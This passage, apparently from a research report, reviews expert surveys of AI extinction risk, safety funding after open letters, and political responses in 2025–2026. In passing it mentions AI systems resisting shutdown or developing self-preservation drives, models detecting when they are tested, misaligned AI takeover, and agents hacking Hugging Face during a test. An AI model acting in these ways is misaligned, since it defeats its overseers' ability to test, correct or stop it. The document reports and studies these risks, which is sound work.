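Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two thirds worked in universities, and about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. The participants rated their agreement with nine statements.

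The answers formed two loose clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Field links two beliefs when their correlation is above 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of people must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

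About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. A researcher can hold both views if she thinks her field should monitor a danger that newspapers exaggerate.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, even if their final goals were very different. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field's abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, which makes it sound more obscure than the detailed results do.

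Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence. The safety researchers in the sample had chosen their careers because of that concern, and ten such people can noticeably change a correlation in a sample of 111. The link was also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

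The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Just over half the sample thought sufficiently advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, so at least one in seven participants believed this while knowing no more about instrumental convergence than the term.

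In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts, so the results don't depend on who chooses to read what. The texts included a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence against the view that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument, because five minutes of reading teaches people much less than studying the field would. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, too few to detect a small effect.

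Unfamiliarity may lower concern, but it probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. In ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% overall. Even if thinking more about the subject caused that whole difference, most researchers' estimates would still be far below those of safety specialists.

### Forecasters, language researchers and safety specialists

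Other surveys have produced medians from well under 1% to 25%, but for different events.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | Median 2% |
| Language researchers (Michael and colleagues) | 2022 | AI catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agree it is plausible |
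| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| General existential risk experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Safety summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

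The language researchers were asked whether an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. This is easier to accept than extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, yet only 36% agreed and 64% rejected it. Respondents had to decide what "plausible" means, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance might or might not call it plausible. If most people use the word only for chances of at least 10%, the result is close to that of ESPAI, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad effect.

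Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differed about eightfold in the 2022 tournament, although the two groups had answered the same question and spent months trading arguments. According to Hadshar, they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate, so their track records don't show which is right.

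The summit attendees' estimates differ most from those of the other groups. All 59 gave at least 5%, so the lowest estimate there matched the median in ESPAI. Nine gave 70% or more, and the average was 34%. The question they answered wasn't limited to AI, and one attendee said most of their estimate for extinction came from the effects of new technology in general, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

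Attendees also read "disempowerment" in different ways, so two who expected the same future could give very different numbers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people deliberately hand over to AI successors that share many human values.

The median year summit attendees gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% gave a year no later than 2035. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This is easier to meet than ESPAI's full automation of labour, which requires every occupation, but the difference in definition can't explain all of the gap between 2033 and ESPAI's 2116. Such a meeting also attracts few people who expect AGI next century. Attendees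 who gave earlier years tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Safety specialists' estimates of risk can vary with who answers and how the question is asked. In an earlier survey, 44 people who researched long-term AI issues gave a median probability of 30% that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future by not doing what its operators intended. Another survey, of 75 specialists, had a median of only 10%, even though its question was broader and also covered deliberate misuse. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who were unusually pessimistic, made up about a fifth of those who named an employer in the first survey and almost none in the second. Excluding both them and the people who named no employer lowers the first median only to 26%. The answer format may explain some of the remaining gap. People in the second survey chose from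 a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal.

People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard were more pessimistic still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer to a slightly reworded version of *ESPAI*'s broadest extinction question fell between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

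Risk estimates can also be high because a survey defines catastrophe broadly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a severe enough series of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. The risks also overlap heavily, since an AI-designed weapon would count under several headings. The chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore be lower than the 85% implied by 18 independent risks of exactly 10% each.

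### Researchers and the public

Researchers differ from the public mainly in how much good they expect from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which 57% of the public thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and 28% thought the risks were greater. More than a third of the public saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, against fewer than 1% of researchers. Yet disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the three harms both groups chose most often.

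The London team reports that Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the risks and benefits they saw. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were more often simply positive (21% against 4%), and the public more often sceptical (25% against 10%). In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Expertise goes with more enthusiasm in all three comparisons, but there is little sign that it removes concern about the dangers.

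### Which disagreements are real

AI researchers agree on more than the headline figures suggest. In every large sample, more of them are hopeful than fearful, and most who gave probabilities didn't rule out disaster. They also put misinformation and misuse near the top of their concerns, whether they rate a list or write their own answers.

Question wording explains the differences within one sample, such as ESPAI's averages of 9% and 16.2%. It also explains most of the gap between ESPAI's 5% and the London team's 3%, because the two figures measure different things. The results from the Harvard audience and the summit attendees depend more on who answered, since no plausible change of wording would raise a typical researcher's answer from 5% to 50%.

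The question can't explain why the superforecasters and AI experts of 2022 disagreed, and each group had heard the other's case, so their disagreement is probably real. The disagreement between people who expect advanced AI to remain a tool and people who expect it to act on its own goals is probably real too. Someone who believes an off switch will always work has little reason to put the chance of extinction even at 1%, while someone who expects AI to resist being switched off could reasonably put it far higher. Tests of how capable AI systems behave when people try to stop them could change both their minds, but another survey is unlikely to.

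## What they have done to research priorities and funding

Statements and surveys can change what researchers work on by changing what funders pay for. To show that a text had this effect, one would want evidence that it named research problems, that funders or employers cited it when they later offered money or jobs, and some reason to think they wouldn't have offered them anyway. The last is usually the hardest to establish. Suppose a foundation's board sets aside $5 million for AI safety in March, a group of researchers publishes a letter in June, and the foundation quotes the letter when it announces its grants in July. The letter didn't lead the board to set aside the money, though it may have changed which projects received it.

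The best case comes from two years before the Asilomar principle on research funding, which named some questions but no sum and no payer.

### The 2015 letter and its grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind signed it, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The letter came with a document on research priorities. In its later call for proposals, the institute said the field had so far worked on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", and asked for research on making AI systems do what people want.

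In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, whose conference in Puerto Rico he had attended that month. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced the gift on 15 January (CSER, 2015). Most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. The institute then invited proposals for the first $6 million and published the priorities document alongside the call, so applicants could see which problems it had in mind.

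Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won, or about one in eight. Their grants came to about $7 million, because the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The winning projects covered a wide range of subjects:

- how AI systems could learn what people prefer by watching their behaviour (three projects)
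- how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values
- how AI systems could explain their decisions to people
- how a learning system could notice that it doesn't know how to handle a new situation
- how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial
- how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control"

Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the largest grant was $1.5 million. It was probably the £1 million that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER received for policy and technical research, which Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced on 1 July. The other 36 projects would then have averaged a little over $150,000 each.

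One of the smallest grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, which ran the first ESPAI the following year. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, expected this and a smaller grant from Oxford to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

The letter therefore named problems and was cited in the funding that followed. It is less clear whether the money would have come anyway. Kumar reports that the signatures moved Musk to give, and quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Few statements have signatures that a donor has named, on record, as his reason for giving. But the quotation comes from the institute that received the money, and Musk had already expressed worries about AI in public and was already an adviser to CSER. He might well have given something without the letter. The letter and the conference seem more likely to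 have affected when he gave, how much, and to whom. An open competition also sent the money to people outside the small circle already working on AI risk, including Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Manuela Veloso, a past president.

Open Philanthropy Project added to Musk's money for the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the extra proposals without their contribution. They thought some of the 37 projects would probably have found money elsewhere, though it was "far from clear" that most would. They described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. If that is right, many applicants had no obvious alternative. Open Philanthropy had already made AI risks a priority in March 2015, though, so it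 might have spent the money on the same cause in another way.

Even with funding, the priorities document had limited influence on what researchers did. Some applicants told the Open Philanthropy Project that they couldn't tell which research was eligible. The institute advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because a grant that small hardly justified a long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects until the extra money arrived.

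The grants are the clearest known effect of a statement on research, but they don't show that the research was useful. Open Philanthropy thought the biggest risk was that the research wouldn't help the field at all, and it didn't expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were going.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, a decade later, was meant to provide a more detailed research agenda. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several government AI safety institutes. They took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit their employers.

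A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. They drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, and on existing research agendas. They sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds of comments, aiming to keep points of broad consensus. They report no vote like the one at Asilomar, so readers can't tell how many participants would have removed a particular item.

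The 2025 edition covers three areas of technical research. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. The contributors also identified safety research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

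This covers nearly everything a technical safety researcher might do, so by itself it gives a funder little help in choosing. A second conference, held on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, led to a more selective text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the most urgent work under headings such as cyber misuse, biological security and loss of control. For loss of control, one priority is tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. The contributors also added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention wasn't enough. This area includes work such as patching vulnerable software faster. A companion report has ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

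Part of the 2026 text warns against relying on research funding alone. The contributors thought existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had used them. For instance, they considered the science for addressing sexual abuse images fairly mature and saw standards and adoption as the main obstacle. A funder who agreed might pay for less work on new detection methods and more on getting companies to use existing ones.

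Contributors to the Consensus hope it will "inform research funding", but there is little sign so far that it has led to any. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority present the 2025 edition as a shared roadmap for governments and developers, but name no funder that has adopted it. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) grant call offered up to S$1.2 million per proposal, but it came out on 15 April, eleven days before the conference, so it was not a response to the Consensus. The Consensus could still have influenced the choice of winners later that year.

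Even if a participating institute funds one of the listed topics, it will be hard to know whether the list was the reason. The committee took its first draft partly from the research agendas of the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so if one of them funded work on its own agenda, that work would fit both the Consensus and its earlier plans. It would be better evidence if a national science funder that had no such agenda before 2025 took its categories from the Consensus.

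### The AAAI's panel and survey

The AAAI asked more broadly where AI research as a whole should go. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the question from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Francesca Rossi, the AAAI's president and one of the winners of the 2015 grants, chaired the panel. AAAI (2025) published its report in March, with chapters on 17 topics, including evaluation, ethics and safety, and the role of universities.

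The panel also surveyed the research community and got 475 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

The first result may give funders a reason to support alternatives to ever larger models, but they should repeat the survey before basing a budget on the 76%. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents worked in universities. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so researchers there have some reason to hope that progress will come from new ideas, though that doesn't make them wrong. Their answers also predate 2026, when AI solved mathematical problems that most surveyed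 researchers had thought were decades from being solved, though this doesn't show that scaling will lead to AGI.

The 77% is weaker evidence about safety than it sounds. A researcher who builds software to read X-rays and has no interest in AGI, or in AI safety as a field, would naturally choose the acceptable balance. Other answers to the same survey show that this choice need not imply much caution. TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, while 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it.

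At least one later report on research policy builds on the panel's work. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) came out of discussions with AAAI Fellows and other researchers, and describes itself as complementing the panel's effort. This shows that people who plan research read the panel's report, but not that anyone funded different work because of it.

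### Whether researchers want more safety research

ESPAI asked more directly how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. It defined this research as AI research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than at making them more capable.

| Survey | Answers | Wanted more priority for safety research | Major statements since the previous survey |
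|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | (first survey) |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | Asilomar principles |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | Pause letter, extinction statement |

According to AI Impacts, only 11% in 2016 thought society already gave safety too much priority. The 19-point rise by 2022 is too large to be chance alone. The two-point rise after that could easily be chance. With samples of this size, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight.

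Most of the increase came before the two famous letters of 2023, so those letters can't have caused it. The 2023 survey took place a few months after them, and about a year after ChatGPT came out, but the share had barely moved. The large rise came during a period that included both the Asilomar principles and six years of progress in AI, and the survey can't separate their effects. It also can't measure the effect of the 2015 letter, because nobody had asked the question before then.

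Answers to this question also depend on how much priority safety already gets. A researcher who thinks 5% of AI research should be about safety would answer "more" if the current share were 1% and "less" if it were 6%. If society did give safety more priority between 2016 and 2023, researchers who still wanted more in 2023 were asking for a higher level than before. The steady result after the 2023 letters could therefore hide some change in opinion.

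Respondents also didn't have to say what should get less. A funder with a fixed budget has to take the money for a safety project from something else, perhaps from the respondent's own field. Asking respondents to divide $100 million among ten kinds of AI research would show how much other research they would give up for safety.

### Important, hard and no more valuable to work on

The survey asked about one safety problem and included a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about it. He warns that a very capable AI system may do what people literally tell it to do instead of what they want. For example, a system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might cancel the appointments.

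In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. All three ratings had risen since 2016, when two thirds of researchers thought the problem at least moderately important and only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as others.

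Calling a problem very important and then ranking it level with everything else seems odd at first. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* calls it "crazy" not to put the problem among the most important in the field. One reader replied with a remark that goes back to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Another reader, commenting on thezvi, suggested that researchers may think alignment can't be solved yet, or at all.

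A respondent could consistently rate Russell's problem as very important, very hard and no more valuable to work on than a typical problem in AI. Suppose the respondent believes that solving Russell's problem would be worth ten times as much as solving the typical problem, but that a year's work on it has a 1% chance of success, against 10% for the typical problem. The expected value of a year's work is then the same for both.

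A funder's best course depends on why respondents answered as they did. If they thought nobody had a good idea, small grants to many people with different approaches would make more sense than one large programme, at least until one of the approaches began to work. Open Philanthropy reasoned roughly this way in 2015, when it welcomed the variety of the proposals because it was too early to know which directions would matter.

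If respondents thought the work could wait until AI was more advanced, their answer depends on when they expect that to happen. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047, so waiting ten years might have seemed harmless. Someone who now expects it ten years sooner has lost most of that time and should want the work to start earlier, even if she thinks the problem is no more important than before.

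Respondents may also have had other kinds of safety research in mind when they asked for more of it. The definition covers work on bias, misuse and unreliable software, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that many more researchers worry about misuse and misinformation than about existential risk. The 70% figure is therefore good support for spending more on AI safety in general, but a foundation can't fairly cite it for work on superintelligence.

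The surveys' funding is also a reason for caution, because a funder may like to have its judgment confirmed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund work on AI risks before the first ESPAI, so the surveys can't have caused that choice. But the organisers published the result on Russell's problem along with the rest, even though it hardly helps the case for alignment research.

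### What safety specialists would fund

The 59 people who answered the survey before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security had different priorities from the wider field. They rated whether the community working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each type of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

Respondents most wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This topic scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 respondents asked for more or much more work on it. Takeover by a misaligned AI system, the danger most closely related to Russell's problem, scored −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later tended to want fewer.

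Respondents could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Their leading choices included advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

Safety specialists may still think technical research is important. They were asked where extra resources should go, and their community already spends a good deal on technical work. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, were judging society's priorities, and safety is a small part of AI research overall. The same person could want society to do more technical safety research and also want a specialist foundation to spend its next dollar on policy.

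Critics pointed out that the organisers had recommended several essays arguing for more attention to human takeover, and that some attendees read them before answering. One organiser thought this had less effect than the critics implied, because many people had probably answered before reading any of the essays. Critics also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Someone who assumed a fixed budget had to mark some risks down to mark others up, while someone who imagined a growing budget could mark them all up. The −0.14 for misaligned AI is so close to zero that a few people who assumed a fixed budget could account for it.

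In their essays, the attendees also broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent rather than money. If so, a funder might do more good by training researchers, or by helping experienced people start new organisations, than by adding to existing grants. A funder who followed the Singapore Consensus wouldn't support most of what these specialists wanted, because its contributors left AI policy research out of scope.

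## How governments, companies and critics have responded

Governments can take up a statement more easily than research funders can, because they can quote it without spending anything. Officials have copied these texts into resolutions and speeches since 2018. Tracing the words to their source is easy, but showing that they changed what any government or company did is much harder.

### Quotations in official texts

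California legislators recited all 23 Asilomar principles in resolutions in 2018 and 2023. The conference certainly influenced these resolutions, since they copied its list. But resolutions of this kind only express the legislature's opinion. One of the principles is that AI able to improve itself rapidly must be under strict controls, yet reciting it did not change the legal duties of companies building such systems in California.

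The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 reached more senior officials. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address that September. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted it in a speech in October, shortly before hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It probably helped that the statement was only 22 words long, so a politician could read it out in full.

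Neither quotation shows that the statement changed policy. The Commission had already proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the British government had announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement. The statement more plausibly changed how leaders could talk, because a prime minister who mentioned human extinction could now point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Grace and colleagues mention the two letters of 2023 and governments' first steps towards regulating AI as events of the same year, but don't examine whether one led to the other.

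### After *Pacing the Frontier*

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. On 12 September one of the signers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in an essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

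The July signers wanted the option to slow down later, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted to "slow the pace" of improvement now so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His title repeats the July statement's central word, which is good evidence that he took his vocabulary from that campaign. The repetition does little to show that the campaign changed his mind, because he had been part of it.

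Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him, the first being how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and learning, said the essay was prompted by an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI was running. His commentary, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" through a network of hijacked computers.

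The company also faced pressure from inside. Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He complained that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Amodei may have been writing his essay long before the announcement, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation influenced it.

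The July statement could still have influenced Amodei by showing him that a call for a slowdown would have support among his own staff and at rival companies. Advocates of common knowledge hope it will have this effect, but this account is a guess about his reasons, and faster progress and the hack are enough to explain the essay.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other heads of large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, joined Amodei's call within two days. Their support is documented as a response to Amodei, but not to the July statement. Hassabis can't have got the idea from the statement, because when Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, signed it, she named him in her comment among the leaders who supported being able to slow down.

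The subject reached the United Nations later that month, according to a summary of the week's events that accompanies *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

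Guterres's phrase suggests that the campaign's vocabulary had spread to the UN in under two months. But that week, after the attack on Hugging Face, a UN-backed scientific panel had also warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Governments had a serious incident to react to, and might have spent the week on AI even if no employee had signed anything.

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI on the same day that Guterres spoke. This matters more for the July request than anything else that week, since the signers had addressed it to his government and asked for an international effort. He didn't rule out the request entirely, because a government can pay for research on how to verify a slowdown without accepting an international authority.

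On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that the first deadlines are for setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. Auditors may well make the companies more careful, but the statement's signers had asked for a means of slowing AI development across several countries, which auditors do not provide. The accord came two months after the statement, and that timing is so far the main evidence that the two are connected.

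Amodei, who had signed the statement in July, published a second part of his essay in November. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. We don't know whether the other 1,170 signers would support his plan, because they had agreed only that someone should develop the tools.

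The Future of Life Institute's 2017 principles allowed developers to build self-improving AI under strict control, but in September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, called for a halt to developing recursive self-improvement. He also called for licences for AI systems and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

### What warnings do to public opinion

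Politicians may also respond to a warning because voters have. The most detailed recent evidence on whether the case for extinction risk persuades people comes from a single evening at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superintelligence.

About 180 people attended. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience had the last 13 minutes. Attendees anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event, 129 of them beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

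*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was because people could only choose between ranges.

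People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. This table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much they had heard before | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
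| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The drop among the experts comes from two people. The overall rise is too lopsided to be chance, but something other than the arguments could explain it. The audience knew which answers the speaker would like, and he was also one of the researchers. Some of the 40 people who answered only beforehand may have left early because they weren't convinced. Nobody asked the same people again a month later, and the study had no comparison group that spent the hour on something else.

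The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed by a student association in 2024 agreed with the same sentence, and 70% of 1,001 American voters did in a national poll in July 2023. The event therefore shows that an hour of argument can change the views of people who chose to hear it, most of whom were already worried.

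Evidence about the effect of an hour of argument doesn't show how a signed statement affects readers, who get only a sentence and a list of names. In Field's experiment, which is closer to that situation, AI researchers read for a few minutes and their opinions barely changed.

Critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people different headlines about AI and asked how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

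This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both extinction and harms such as biased hiring software. A survey lets them select both, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which to hear about.

### Who paid for the survey

ESPAI's critics think its funding influenced its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its money and increasingly ranks AI among the worst threats to humanity.

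Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading its questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

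The median answer was also 5% on the broadest extinction question, which didn't include the assumption Dietterich disliked. So that assumption doesn't seem to have produced the number in the headlines.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version of the question did name a cause, people's inability to control AI, and the answers to it were slightly higher, so more detail wouldn't necessarily have made the results less alarming. But van Erven is right that a person who has no idea how AI could cause extinction can still type "5", and Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk with any care. That doubt is reasonable, given how much the public's answers changed when Karger's team reworded a similar question.

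Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers thought extinction was a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She answered the charge of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

Her beliefs matter less than her methods, which outsiders can examine. She and her colleagues reported results for each question wording separately and published their data, so Adamczewski, who wasn't on the team, could recalculate the forecasts.

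Open data can't correct the choice of topics, though, because nobody can reanalyse answers to questions that were never asked. A funder's interests would be most likely to show in that choice. Organisers funded by a trade union might have asked four questions about wages and one about extinction. The fairest defence is that ESPAI's organisers also asked about other dangers, and reported that researchers were more concerned about deepfakes.

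Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised the mix of respondents, since the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that other busy, senior people did the same. Highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but those who did gave much the same answers about extremely bad outcomes as other respondents, so including more of them would probably have changed those results little.

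Her point about the conferences is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four venues they added in 2023 had similar opinions to people from the original two. But all six are technical venues, so this is little evidence of what researchers who study AI's effects on society think.

### What companies gain by warning

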